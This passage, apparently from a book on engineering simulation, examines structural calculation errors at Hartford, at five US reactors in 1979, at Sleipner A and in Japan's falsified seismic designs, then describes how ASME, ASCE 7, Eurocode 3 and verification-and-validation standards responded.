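Five years earlier, when workers had raised the frame into position, inspectors measured a sag twice as large as the program had predicted. According to Hoke, the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, the designers replied that the calculation included simplifying assumptions and that a difference of this size was to be expected. This was a poor answer, because deflection is usually the easiest quantity to calculate. Even the one-element model of the steel bar came within 4% of the true stretch. An error of 100% suggested that the model did not match the structure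 on the pylons.

A subcontractor then found that panels would not fit on the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or pay for the delay. The year after workers finished the roof, a citizen told the city it looked unsafe. The engineers and the contractor again said it was fine.

Hartford usually required an independent review of projects this large but did not require one for the arena. According to the Zetlin report, a review would probably have uncovered the errors. By 2001, Connecticut was one of the few states that required such reviews for certain buildings.

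### Five reactors, 1979

In 1978, a supplier told the operators of Beaver Valley 1, a reactor in Pennsylvania, that some valves in its emergency cooling pipes were heavier than the designers had assumed. Stone & Webster, the firm that had designed the plant, was already recalculating the stresses in the pipes with a newer program. Its engineers found stresses above the limit at several pipe support points.

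The explanation took five months to come out. According to a chronology the NRC sent to Congress, the plant's owner first blamed hand calculations, then withdrew that report. In December the owner said that the old and new programs added forces differently and that the old method had been acceptable for a plant of that age. An NRC inspector had asked whether the error might affect other pipes or plants, and kept phoning the site for information. In January 1979 the inspector's office sent the question to NRC headquarters.

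NRC staff asked to see a computer run. Stone & Webster had a policy of not handing over such data, so the parties arranged a meeting for March 8 instead. The staff arrived thinking that both programs were sound and that the mistake was in the model or the input. They learned that the older program, PIPESTRESS, combined earthquake loads in a way that could cancel them out.

An earthquake shakes a plant horizontally and vertically at once, and both motions can stress the same point in a pipe. The program calculated the highest stress from each motion separately, then added the two with their plus or minus signs. Suppose that the horizontal motion gives 80 MPa and the vertical motion gives −60 MPa. There are three ways to combine them:

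| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add with signs (PIPESTRESS) | 80 − 60 | 20 MPa |
| Square root of the sum of the squares | √(80² + 60²) | 100 MPa |
| Add without signs | 80 + 60 | 140 MPa |

The subtraction is wrong because each figure is a peak, with no record of when it occurs. The pipe shakes back and forth, so when the stress from one motion peaks, the other motion may be pushing the same way or hardly pushing at all. An analyst can subtract one stress from another only after calculating how both change over time, which is far more complex. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares accounts for the two peaks seldom coinciding.

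On March 13, 1979, the NRC's director of reactor regulation ordered the owner of the two Surry reactors in Virginia to shut one down within 48 hours and keep the other, already down for repairs, out of service (Denton 1979). The NRC issued similar orders for Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee. It worried that one earthquake could both break a cooling pipe and disable the emergency cooling meant to deal with the break.

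The AEC had licensed these plants before it had any guidance on combining earthquake loads. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* says that some firms added the loads with their signs, others added the absolute values, and others took the square root of the sum of the squares. The agency issued guidance in December 1974, but its staff did not check whether older plants had used a method it now considered unacceptable. By October 1979 the NRC had listed 25 operating reactors whose designers had used the faulty method on at least one system.

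*Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979) reports that Stone & Webster had to repeat more than 200 computer runs. Replacement electricity cost $160,000 to $450,000 a day per plant. Maine Yankee's order ended in May, and the other plants' orders ended in August.

The repairs at Beaver Valley were modest. The NRC reported that engineers had to modify six pipe supports, add three shock absorbers and reinforce at least one branch connection. About 95% of the calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within their limits in the plant's design earthquake. The other 5% would have done so only in much weaker shaking, possibly as little as 40% of the design level.

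These figures probably understate the effect of the error, because the engineers changed other assumptions in the same recalculation. They used a more realistic model of how the soil and buildings move together, and many supports passed only after they removed one of the loads from the calculation, as newer ASME rules allowed. Kenneke noted that when a stress came out too high, the companies did a more detailed analysis before committing to equipment changes. This was legitimate, since the original calculation had been too cautious in some respects, but it meant that companies used new analysis to reduce the repairs that an earlier analysis had made necessary.

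The NRC's *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) asked every reactor owner to explain how its programs combined earthquake loads and to show that the programs had been checked against benchmark problems or other programs. Owners of operating plants had 10 days to answer. A contractor, Parameter, Inc., later reviewed the replies, and its *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* found that the NRC could close the matter at 111 of 124 facilities.

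The NRC had begun preparing its own benchmark problems in 1974, after its staff noticed how many stress programs they had to review. Brookhaven National Laboratory published the first five in December 1977. Until then applicants had verified their programs with simple problems, which could easily have missed this error because it mattered only where a pipe responded in the same direction to both motions. For the restarts, the NRC made the companies solve Brookhaven's problems, had Brookhaven repeat one real pipe calculation from each plant, and read the relevant parts of the program code.

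### Sleipner A, 1991

Norwegian Contractors had built eleven large concrete bases for oil and gas platforms before it began Sleipner A for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The new base was 110 metres high, with 24 hollow cells that let it float and four shafts to hold up the deck. The walls of such a base have to be thick enough to resist the sea but thin enough for it to float, so designers cannot simply add concrete to be safe.

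On August 23, 1991, workers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to practice for fitting the deck. They heard a bang, and water rushed into one of the shafts. The base sank within 18 minutes and collapsed into rubble on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped.

The wall that broke was part of a tricell, one of the 32 triangular spaces between neighboring cells. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, which pressed outward on their walls. To calculate the forces, the designers had divided the structure into about 23,000 finite elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the calculated shear forces in this area, which tend to slide one part of a wall past the next, were only 53% of the correct values. A summary from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF gives the equivalent figure, a 47%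 underestimate, and attributes it to an inaccurate finite-element model of the tricell.

Wackers (2004), who interviewed several of the designers, puts the shortfall at about 43% in *Resonating Cultures* and explains how the mesh became so coarse. The team had made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that they were too long for their thickness. To shorten them, it added a triangular element in each corner of the tricell, which left four elements across the wall instead of six. The team considered this a smart solution that would not affect accuracy, and nobody objected in the design reviews.

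The shear force was only half of the problem. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, give the depths of water at which the wall would fail according to different calculations:

| | Depth of water pressing on the wall |
|---|---|
| Needed while the deck is being fitted, when the base sits deepest | 70 m |
| Needed with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Predicted by the Norwegian code's formula | 120 m |
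| Predicted by a later nonlinear analysis | 62 m |
| Estimated depth at which the wall failed | 65 m |

The formula came from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which drew on the American Concrete Institute's 1971 code. It overestimated how much compression along a wall helps the wall resist shear. Since 120 metres is more than the 105 required, the designers could apparently have corrected the mesh and still approved the wall. Statoil's investigators likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

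The wall also had too little steel at that spot. The small bars that tie its two faces together stopped just below where it broke. Longer bars across the corner, or tie bars higher up the wall, would have let the tricell resist about 20 metres more water. That would have prevented the sinking but left the wall well short of the required 105 metres.

The 62-metre figure is impressive, although the University of Toronto analysts already knew that the wall had failed. They got it on their first run, with a program they had based on earlier laboratory tests of reinforced concrete, so they had not adjusted it to match Sleipner. The contractor also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the causes that the engineers had identified, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

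Several organizations had accepted the design. Statoil audited the contractor's quality procedures and found them satisfactory. Norwegian regulations required an independent reviewer, but Wackers found that Veritec, the firm Statoil hired for this, checked only the documents Statoil sent it. Veritec had run the main analysis itself on earlier platforms. Norwegian Contractors first took over that work on Sleipner A, after estimating that it could do the job in half the time another firm had quoted.

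Wackers argues that there was "no error" in the design because the team followed the rules and sound practice, and the mistakes became visible only afterward. This helps explain why reviewers accepted the change to the mesh, but it is unconvincing as a judgment of the calculation, because a result that gives half the real shear is wrong even if the mistake was hard to notice. Collins and colleagues think the designers could have noticed it, since simple hand calculations can give most of the important quantities for even a complex structure.

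The replacement gave some support to that view. The base had cost $180 million, and the total loss was about $700 million. Statoil had contracts to deliver gas from October 1993, and finding every flaw in the computer routines would have taken too long, so engineers designed the new base by hand with 1970s methods. They had finished the design, and builders had put up most of the structure, before the new computer results were ready. Equinor Industriminne adds that the new base had larger safety margins and much more steel, so its success shows that hand methods were adequate but not that they were precise.

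The American Concrete Institute's code was slower to change, and in 2000 it still had the shear provisions that had influenced the Norwegian formula. Ivar (1997), in a paper for SINTEF, recommended that commercial programs automatically warn users when a result might be wrong. Such a warning would help with errors from the mesh, but it would not have caught the error in the formula.

### Falsified earthquake calculations in Japan, 2005

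In 2005 it emerged that a Japanese architect, Hidetsugu Aneha, had falsified earthquake calculations submitted for building permits. As a result, builders had put up apartment blocks and hotels with too little reinforcing steel.

Japan had allowed private companies to check designs and inspect buildings since 1998, and many people blamed these companies. The construction ministry, MLIT, replied that government offices had also inadequately reviewed some of the falsified designs, and that the share of buildings inspected on completion had risen from 38% to 73% between the 1998 and 2004 fiscal years. The ministry was defending its own reform, and more frequent inspections are not necessarily better ones. But the government offices' failures support its conclusion that the whole system of review was at fault.

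Before 2007, an applicant who used a structural program certified by the ministry could leave out part of the calculation record. This was a reasonable way to save work, because the calculations for an apartment block can run to hundreds of pages. But the certification covered only the program, not what the applicant typed into it or did with the printout. The omitted intermediate steps also included figures that an inspector could have used to find a contradiction.

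After the scandal, the ministry wanted to know how common bad calculations were. NILIM, the government's research institute for land and infrastructure, worked with academics and practicing engineers to check the documents and recalculate two groups of buildings:

| Sample | Buildings | Errors in the calculation, but still earthquake-resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that private inspection companies had checked | 103 | About 24% |
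| Apartment blocks and other buildings across the country | 389 | About 13% |

Only about 5 of the 492 buildings, or 1%, were not earthquake-resistant. About 75 others had errors that did not make them unsafe. Most of these errors came from models that did not match the actual building in matters the rules left to the designer's judgment. Deliberate fraud had led to the survey, but the most common problem it found was an error that honest engineers can easily make.

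The survey covered buildings with relatively severe design conditions, so its percentages do not apply to all Japanese buildings. The difference between 24% and 13% also does not prove that private companies were worse at checking, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures are still valuable because they include buildings that had not failed. Hartford and Sleipner show that a modeling error can destroy a structure, but not how often engineers make such errors without the structure failing.

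The margins in the code apparently absorbed most of the mistakes, which may be reassuring. But the errors had passed inspection, and nothing in the review system ensured that the next one would be small. NILIM treated the designers' poor judgment as a problem to solve alongside fraud.

The government revised the Building Standards Act and the law on architects, and NILIM lists the main changes that took effect from 2007:

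- A second review checks whether the structural calculations for certain buildings are suitable, in addition to the ordinary check for a permit.
- A new class of architect specializes in structural design.
- A new certification system is meant to prevent falsification by using an integrated program, which carries the calculation through from beginning to end and leaves fewer places to substitute figures.
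- The structural standards now include guidance that used to be spread across many notices and commentaries, so that designers have less room for differing interpretations.
- The government regularly takes a sample of calculations and checks them again.

The fourth change moved judgment into the rules, as ASME's table of stress categories had done. NILIM found that some areas had too little research to write a rule, so from 2008 the government paid for experiments to fill the gaps.

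### What would have caught each error

The four cases involved different kinds of mistakes. Validating the program would have caught only one of them:

| Case | Type of error | Would validating the program have caught it? | What else could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | Model | No | Investigating the doubled sag |
| Five reactors | Program | Yes, if the test shook a pipe in both directions | A second program with a different method |
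| Sleipner A | Mesh, plus the code's formula and the placing of the steel | No | A finer mesh or hand calculation for the force, and a test of the joint for its strength |
| Aneha's buildings | Falsified calculations and poor checking | No | Recalculating from the drawings |
| Buildings in the Japanese surveys | Mostly model | No | An independent engineer questioning the model |

In the reactor case, PIPESTRESS did the addition as its programmers intended, so a hand check using the same rule would have found nothing wrong. The error became visible only when Stone & Webster used a program based on a different assumption.

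A program's good record can also mislead people who rely on it. NASTRAN, the program used for the Sleipner analysis, was widely used and had no known defect relevant to that work. The Norwegian designers had run it in ten earlier studies and trusted it more than the alternative. But they could not tell from that experience whether four elements were enough to model this wall.

Four famous cases cannot show how common each type of error is. Program errors may be rarer, or they may attract less attention when an agency finds them before an earthquake exposes them. The Japanese surveys are better evidence because they started from a group of buildings rather than a list of disasters, and most of the errors they found were also in the model. However, the buildings were designed largely with established programs, so the surveys provide little evidence about new software.

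Thin margins made two of the errors more dangerous. The engineer Henry Petroski, whom Martin and Delatte quote, argued that computers encourage designers to make every part as light as the code allows, which leaves little room for mistakes in calculation or construction. Sleipner's designers specified some walls as 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. Japan's figures suggest that reserve strength made errors less dangerous there, since most buildings with faulty calculations were still strong enough.

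Reviewers had a chance to find all of these errors, but Hartford waived its review, Veritec saw only a selection of the documents, and the NRC did not apply its 1974 guidance to older plants. The measures that followed depended on the type of error. The NRC, which had found a faulty method inside a program, required test problems and read the code. Japan, where designers and inspectors were at fault, added a second reviewer. To find a missing brace or a wall modeled with too few elements, that reviewer has to build a separate model from the drawings, which takes far more work.

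## Nonlinear simulation in vessel and earthquake codes, 1991 to 2026

Sixteen years before Japan added its second reviewer, US earthquake rules began to require independent review of nonlinear simulation, a harder kind of calculation that follows a structure after its steel has yielded or its concrete has cracked. ASME's 2007 rewrite of Section VIII, Division 2, set out full nonlinear procedures for pressure vessels and allowed thinner walls.

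### Splitting a computed stress into categories

ASME's stress categories suited the hand methods of the 1960s. A designer first calculated the stress from pressure and then the forces that held neighboring parts together, so primary and secondary stresses came from separate steps. A finite-element program solves for everything at once and gives the total stress at each point, without showing how much of it balances the load.

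To use ASME's limits, the analyst draws a line through the wall and splits the stress along it, which engineers call linearization. If the wall has thickness $t$ and $x$ is the distance from its inside surface, the membrane stress and the bending stress at the inside surface are

$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t \sigma\,dx \qquad\qquad \sigma_b = \frac{6}{t^2}\int_0^t \sigma\left(\frac{t}{2}-x\right)dx$$

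The first is the average. The second comes from the straight-line stress pattern that would bend the wall as much as the real one does. Whatever remains is peak stress. Suppose the program gives a stress that falls along a curve, $100 + 300(1 - x/t)^2$ MPa:

| Position | Total stress (MPa) | Membrane plus bending (MPa) | Remainder (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside surface | 400 | 200 + 150 = 350 | 50 |
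| Middle of the wall | 175 | 200 + 0 = 200 | −25 |
| Outside surface | 100 | 200 − 150 = 50 | 50 |

(Stress acts in several directions at once, and the analyst has to split each component before combining them.)

Under the 1968 limits for the example steel, the 200 MPa average stress fails if the analyst classifies it as general membrane stress (limit 173 MPa) and passes if the analyst classifies it as local membrane stress (limit 260 MPa). Whether the bending stress passes likewise depends on whether the analyst classifies it as primary or secondary, although the program's output is the same in every case.

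Where a nozzle joins a thick shell, two competent analysts could also place the line differently and get different bending stresses.

The Pressure Vessel Research Council, which had checked ASME's fatigue curves on real vessels, sponsored a project on this problem. *Progress report on the PVRC 3D stress criteria guidelines project*, from the manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, covers how each stress category relates to a failure mode, which stresses belong in it, where in the vessel to check it, and how to calculate the membrane and bending parts. The finished project produced ten guidelines and eleven example problems, nine of them with finite-element analyses, according to *Three-Dimensional Stress Criteria*. WRC published the full guidance in February 1998 as Bulletin 429, *3D Stress Criteria Guidelines for Application*. A common procedure makes two analysts more likely to choose the same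 category, but that category can still be wrong.

### Division 2 after 2007

The rewritten Division 2 gives designers three ways to show that a vessel will not collapse. For the 10 MPa vessel of the earlier example, they work like this:

| Method | Metal in the model | Pressure applied | The vessel passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Never yields | 10 MPa | Each category of stress is within its limit |
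| Limit-load | Yields at 325 MPa, then takes no more stress | 15 MPa | The program finds a state in which all forces balance |
| Elastic-plastic | Hardens as it stretches, like real steel | 24 MPa | The program finds a state in which all forces balance |

The two nonlinear methods need no stress categories for this check, because secondary stresses diminish once the modeled metal yields. The rewritten rules recommend these methods where the categories are ambiguous and advise against the elastic method for walls thicker than a quarter of the inside radius, where that method can be unsafe.

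The analyst now has to decide instead whether a program that stops without a solution has reached the collapse load or run into numerical trouble. The analyst also has to choose a fine enough mesh, because a coarse one usually makes the model too stiff, so it can carry a load that would collapse the real vessel. The collapse check doesn't cover cracking at overstretched spots, buckling or repeated loading, so the designer has to check those separately. For the elastic method, ASME replaced the maximum shear theory with the rival theory that had fitted experiments better in the 1960s.

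In the same edition, ASME lowered the design factor on tensile strength from 3 to 2.4, the same factor as in the European pressure-vessel standard of 2002. This raises the allowed stress for the example steel to 520 / 2.4, or 217 MPa, and reduces the wall thickness from 58 mm to 46 mm. The thinner wall saves another 0.6 tonnes of steel per metre.

In 2017 ASME split Division 2 into two classes and gave the factor of 3 back to one of them. Nathan Barkley, in a paper on the 2017 change, compares the divisors:

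| Rules | Divisor on tensile strength | Allowed stress in the example | Wall | Yield strength ÷ hoop stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 3.5 | 149 MPa | 67 mm | 2.3 |
| Division 2, Class 1 | 3.0 | 173 MPa | 58 mm | 2.0 |
| Division 2, Class 2 | 2.4 | 217 MPa | 46 mm | 1.6 |

Barkley stresses that other margins matter besides the one on tensile strength. Lowering the tensile margin from 3 to 2.4 does not raise the allowed stress for a soft steel that yields below half its tensile strength, because that stress is already limited to two-thirds of the yield strength.

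ASME required more in return for the thinner wall. Lower and colleagues list separate Division 2 requirements for the user's design specification, quality control, weld examination and pressure testing. In the specification, the buyer has to state the vessel's expected loads, temperatures and numbers of cycles. A licensed engineer had to certify both that document and the manufacturer's design report, but after 2017 many Class 1 vessels needed neither certification.

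ASME also raised the minimum test pressure from 1.25 to 1.43 times the working pressure. Under the old rule, the 58 mm wall would have reached 217 MPa in the test, or 64% of its yield strength. Under the new rule, the 46 mm wall reaches 310 MPa, or 91%. A test that severe would probably expose a plate that was much too thin or too weak, but it would not expose a fatigue problem, because it loads the vessel only once.

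Designers can also use the new methods without adopting the new margin. Barkley describes Code Case 2695, which lets a manufacturer design a Division 1 vessel by Division 2's rules if it keeps the factor of 3.5. For a manufacturer that uses the code case, the factor no longer depends on the quality of the analysis.

*Technical Basis for Conversion of Non-Mandatory Appendix F of Section III*, by Wen, McKillop and colleagues, traces how optional analysis rules became the norm in the nuclear part of the Code. The rules appeared in a 1974 appendix on the most severe loads that a component has to survive, and after 40 years nearly everyone used them by default. Since the 2017 edition, the design rules have referred to a mandatory version whenever a designer uses analysis for those loads. The engineers who rewrote the appendix aimed to keep the same margins.

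### Earthquake simulation from 1991 to 2016

In ordinary earthquake design, the engineer replaces the shaking with sideways forces, reduces them because the building can yield without falling down, and follows detailing rules that give it that ability. Nonlinear response-history analysis instead simulates the earthquake. It applies a record of ground movement to a model of the building in small time steps, recalculating the stiffness as beams yield and walls crack.

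According to *Response History Analysis for the Design of New Buildings* (Haselton, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the 1991 Uniform Building Code was the first to include a procedure for nonlinear simulation. The code required simulation for buildings on flexible bearings that isolate them from the ground, and for buildings with devices that absorb the energy of shaking. Engineers had to use at least three pairs of horizontal ground motions. With three to six pairs they designed for the worst result, and with seven or more they could use the average. They also had to repeat the analysis with the highest and lowest plausible properties for the bearings or devices.

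The 1997 guidelines for strengthening existing buildings extended the method to structures in general. They also set less conservative limits for nonlinear results, on the grounds that these were probably more accurate than elastic results.

Guidelines for tall buildings came next. In 2008 San Francisco issued a bulletin for towers that broke one of the code's rules, usually the limit on height. The engineer had to show by simulation that the tower would perform as well as one that followed every rule, and still had to do the ordinary elastic check. A Los Angeles council of structural engineers issued similar guidelines in 2005 and gave simulation a larger role in 2008. In 2010 the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center (PEER) published guidelines that dropped the ordinary elastic check but kept a separate check that moderate earthquakes would do little damage, which also set a minimum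 strength.

ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings, moved more slowly. A committee began rewriting its chapter 16, on response-history analysis, in 2005. The draft had not won enough support by 2009, and ASCE left it out of the 2010 edition. A second team finished the work, and the revised chapter appeared in the 2016 edition.

### How chapter 16 works

The standard sets its goal for very severe shaking, which it calls the risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake. If that shaking happens, an ordinary building should have at most a 10% chance of total or partial collapse. The limit is 6% for buildings whose failure would endanger many people and 3% for essential ones such as hospitals. The procedure has these steps:

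1. Design the building by the ordinary elastic rules, for two-thirds of the severe shaking, including a minimum sideways strength.
2. Choose a target spectrum, a curve that gives the peak response of simple structures with different natural periods of vibration. The engineer can use the code's curve or two or more curves for particular earthquake scenarios. Together, the scenario curves must reach at least 75% of the code's curve over the periods that matter for the building.
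3. Select at least 11 pairs of ground motions and adjust them to fit the target.
4. Build a three-dimensional model that includes yielding and loss of strength, and run every motion.
5. Compare the results with the acceptance criteria.
6. Have independent reviewers examine the work.

The scenario curves are more realistic because the code's curve combines the worst values from many earthquakes, and one earthquake is unlikely to produce them all. Using 11 motions is a compromise. It lets an engineer estimate the average sideways movement of a story to within 30%, with 70% confidence, which is much looser than the 95% standard for reactor calculations.

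Under Chapter 16, a building that passes the criteria is assumed to meet the goal. Engineers do not have to calculate its chance of collapse, which could take hundreds of simulations. In a companion paper with the same title, Haselton, Fry and colleagues (2017) explain how the team set the criteria.

The average movement between one floor and the next, called story drift, may reach twice the ordinary limit. Most of the increase only adjusts for differences in calculation. A factor of 1.5 reflects the use of the full severe shaking instead of two-thirds of it, and a factor of 1.25 corrects a mismatch between two numbers in the ordinary rules. Only about 5% is an extra allowance for the better prediction.

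For brittle parts whose failure could bring down several floors, the expected strength must be at least 2.0 times the average calculated force. The team listed the uncertainties and combined them. On the side of the force, these are differences between earthquakes (0.40), errors in the model (0.20) and the use of only 11 motions (0.13), which together give 0.46. On the side of the strength, they are scatter in the strength formula (0.30), its use beyond the test data (0.10) and construction quality and mistakes (0.20), which together give 0.37. Each number is roughly a typical fractional error. In simplified form, the ratio of strength to force that leaves a 10% chance of failure is

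$$e^{\,1.28\sqrt{0.46^2 + 0.37^2}} \approx 2.1$$

The team rounded this to 2.0 and raised it to 2.5 and 3.0 for the two stricter goals. The uncertainties came from published data and the team's judgment.

For equally important ductile parts, the average deformation is limited to 30% of the deformation at which the part stops carrying the building's weight. Laboratories seldom measure that point because they usually stop tests earlier, often when the specimen has lost about 20% of its strength. The chapter therefore offers substitute limits from an older standard.

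The team also had to decide what to do if the model collapsed in some runs. Some engineers held that a few collapses out of 11 mean nothing statistically, so even five should not matter. Others replied that five would strongly suggest a chance of collapse above 10%. The team calculated that a building that just meets the 10% goal would collapse in only about 2.7% of simulations, because the simulations account for differences between earthquakes but not for errors in the model or the construction. Such a building would therefore have a 74% chance ($0.973^{11}$) of no collapse in 11 runs.

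| True chance of collapse in severe shaking | Chance of at most one collapse in 11 runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 15% | 87% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 28% |

The chapter allows one simulated collapse for ordinary buildings if the engineer has scaled the ground motions. It allows none if the engineer has altered them to match the target closely, because matching removes much of the variation. A building with twice the permitted chance of collapse would still pass this test about two times in three, so safety has to depend mostly on the limits on drift and on individual parts.

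### Why simulation needs a reviewer and an ordinary frame does not

Haselton and colleagues state that every code or guideline that has allowed nonlinear response-history analysis has also required independent review. They give three reasons. Small differences in how the engineer models damping or yielding, or scales the ground motions, can change the results substantially. The rules leave much to the engineer's judgment. Many building departments lack the expertise to check the work.

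These reasons apply much less to an ordinary frame. The code gives the forces, limits and details, and a plan checker can test the results with a hand calculation. An engineer can still make a serious modeling error in an ordinary design, as the Japanese surveys found, but two competent engineers who follow the same rules should get similar answers.

The reviewers must understand ground motions, nonlinear modeling, laboratory data and the type of structure. They examine the performance goals, any exceptions to the code, the assumptions, the model and the main results. They also check that the model matches the construction drawings and that the critical parts have suitable details. Their listed tasks do not include building a second model, so they can still miss an error that looks reasonable on paper.

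The team expected reviewers to see the assumptions and ground motions early, partly to save designers from wasted work and partly to stop them from running extra motions after a bad result and reporting only the good results. The same selective reporting would undermine a set of 59 reactor runs.

Under Chapter 16, the reviewers finish by writing to the city's building department, and their letter must include any concerns that they and the designer have not resolved. The department, which lacks the reviewers' expertise, then decides or asks for more advice.

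### Eurocode 3 part 1-14

Eurocode 3 is Europe's common standard for designing steel structures. Its earlier advice on finite-element analysis was scattered over several parts. Laine counts four pages in the main annex in *Numeeristen menetelmien kaytto Eurokoodien kanssa*, a Finnish presentation on numerical methods and the Eurocodes. The draft replacement had 60 pages and was accompanied by a 174-page technical report.

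*EN 1993-1-14* (2025) is that replacement. It covers everyday steel design, whereas ASCE's and ASME's rules for nonlinear simulation concern earthquakes and pressure vessels. In *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis*, Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues (2026) report that the drafting group started work in 2016 and now has 37 members from 17 countries. The technical report was due for a formal vote in 2026. According to the catalogue entry for the British edition, *Eurocode 3* (2025), engineers in the UK should still use the first generation of Eurocodes and can use the new part to prepare for the change.

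The safety factors the standard requires depend on how the engineer uses the calculation. If the program only finds forces or stresses, and the engineer then applies the usual formulas, the formulas' existing safety factors are enough. If the program finds the collapse load directly, the result normally also needs a model factor for errors in the simulation. Suppose the program predicts that a girder will fail at 1,000 kilonewtons, the usual factor is 1.10 and the model factor is 1.05. The design strength is 1,000 / (1.10 × 1.05), or 866 kilonewtons. Research engineers can also use simulations to extend a set of physical tests, applying the same statistics to the simulated results as to the tests.

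Dunai and colleagues say the value of the model factor still needs work. The usual factors already partly allow for modeling errors, so they overlap with the model factor, and the committee has not yet separated the two.

The standard also limits how far the metal may stretch. Most programs do not model cracking, so simulated steel can keep stretching long after real steel would have broken. The engineer must stop at the highest load or at a strain limit, whichever comes first. These strain limits do not cover connections, but another group is writing rules for them.

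The committee intended computed designs to be no less safe than others. If the computed result differs from the traditional one by more than about 15–20%, the engineer has to prove that the model is suitable. The standard then accepts a well-validated result, whether it is higher or lower. This is a useful check against gross errors, and San José's plan checkers would recognize it. It works only where a sound traditional formula exists, and the formula for Sleipner's wall was unsound.

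In routine cases, a second provision lets an engineer who has already verified and validated a model skip that work for similar ones. This saves time but carries some risk. Sleipner's designers had also relied on their earlier studies, so someone still has to judge whether the next model is similar enough.

### Hidden conservatism or cover for errors

Supporters of smaller margins argue that traditional rules waste material because they combine pessimistic assumptions without calculating their total effect. Examples include the code's earthquake curve and the old factor of 4 for vessels. Dunai and colleagues also point to the need to use materials efficiently. On this view, an engineer who calculates the stress in a knuckle, or the movement of a tower, can justifiably remove the margin that covered uncertainty about it.

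Opponents reply that the old factors also covered things that nobody calculated. ASME's 1944 code counted deterioration in service among them, and Hansson's list includes human error and unknown ways of failing. A thinner wall loses the same number of millimetres to corrosion as a thick one. If 6 mm rusts away, the 77 mm wall of 1968 loses 8% of its thickness and the 46 mm wall loses 13%. (Designers usually add metal for expected corrosion, so the difference matters most when the corrosion is worse than they expected.)

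After the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, California required buildings to have a minimum sideways strength, however small the calculated forces were. The ASCE 7 standard kept the rule as a minimum of 4.4% of the building's weight where the design acceleration at short periods equals that of gravity. The 2005 edition dropped this margin because it seemed arbitrary. A study of simulated collapses then found that frame buildings needed it to be acceptably safe, and a supplement restored it, as Haselton and colleagues recount.

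Both sides can cite this episode. The floor protected buildings from a weakness that the rest of the rules missed, although nobody could explain its value when the committee removed it. But nonlinear simulation exposed the mistake before an earthquake did. The team that wrote chapter 16 kept the floor in the elastic step and noted that it controls the design of many tall buildings and is based on precedent with limited verification.

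The components of Chapter 16's factor of 2.0 are public, so the argument can be tested more exactly. A perfect model would remove the 0.20 for modeling errors, but the required factor would fall by only about 4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the earthquakes and the strength of the parts, so better analysis of the building justifies only a small cut, consistent with the 5% that the team allowed on drift.

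The calculation is also limited because it treats errors as ordinary scatter. If the typical modeling error is 20%, fewer than one design in a thousand should underestimate a force as badly as Sleipner's did, at 53% of the true value. The factor of 2.0 would just cover that error if nothing else were wrong. No reasonable factor would have covered the overload in Hartford's roof, and only someone who checks the model can catch a mistake that large.

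There is less evidence for pressure vessels. Lower and colleagues concluded that vessels built to ASME's 2021 edition are as safe as those built to the 2007 edition. But ASME had already lowered the factor to 2.4 in the 2007 edition, so the comparison does not show whether that reduction was safe.

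## Standards for deciding whether a simulation can be believed, 1998 to 2023

The 20% estimate of typical modeling error for ASCE's chapter 16 was based partly on judgment. Engineers in other fields had been writing general procedures for estimating such errors. In 1998 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide to verification and validation (V&V) for simulations of fluid flow. ASME followed with V&V 10 for solid mechanics in 2006 and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer in 2009. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) lists all three as references.

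These standards help an engineer estimate how far a computed result may be from the true value, and someone else decides whether that is close enough. They do not set a minimum strength for a wing or a vessel. The aircraft rule had allowed analysis where experience showed it to be reliable, but did not explain how to measure reliability. Reactor regulators had developed a method for their own accident simulation programs by 1988, and the new standards covered many more kinds of simulation.

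### Estimating the error from the mesh

NAFEMS recommends solving a problem on at least three meshes. A standard calculation then estimates the remaining error from the answers.

Suppose an analyst calculates the peak stress in a part on three meshes, each with elements half the size of the last, and gets 80, 95 and 98.75 MPa. The first refinement raised the answer by 15 MPa and the second by 3.75 MPa, a quarter as much. Engineers describe the speed of this improvement by the order of convergence, $p$. Halving the elements divides the change by $2^p$, so

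$$p = \frac{\ln\left(15 / 3.75\right)}{\ln 2} = 2$$

If the pattern continues, further refinements will add 0.94 MPa, then 0.23 MPa, and so on, for a total of $3.75/(2^2 - 1)$, or 1.25 MPa. This gives a final value of 100 MPa.

The pattern may not continue exactly, so the analyst should not simply report 100 MPa. The usual practice is to report the result from the finest mesh and multiply the estimated remaining error by a safety factor of 1.25:

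$$\frac{1.25 \times 1.25}{98.75} = 1.6\%$$

The analyst therefore reports 98.75 MPa with a mesh uncertainty of 1.6% (the grid convergence index), or a range of about 97.2 to 100.3 MPa. An analyst who has run only the two finer meshes has to assume the order instead of measuring it, so the safety factor is 3 and the uncertainty rises to 3.8%.

Results for the tapered steel bar converge more slowly. Its peak stresses on two, four and eight elements were 80, 89 and 94 MPa, which give an order of convergence of about 0.8 and a mesh uncertainty of about 10%. The true error was 6%, so the estimate was conservative. The theoretical order for stress in these elements is 1, and the lower figure indicates that the meshes are still rather coarse.

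At a perfectly sharp corner, such as the one on the Abaqus lug, each mesh refinement changes the stress by more than the previous one did, so the calculated order of convergence is negative.

The procedure estimates only the error from the mesh. If the designers of the Hartford arena had refined their mesh until the answer stopped changing, their model would still have left out the braces.

### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

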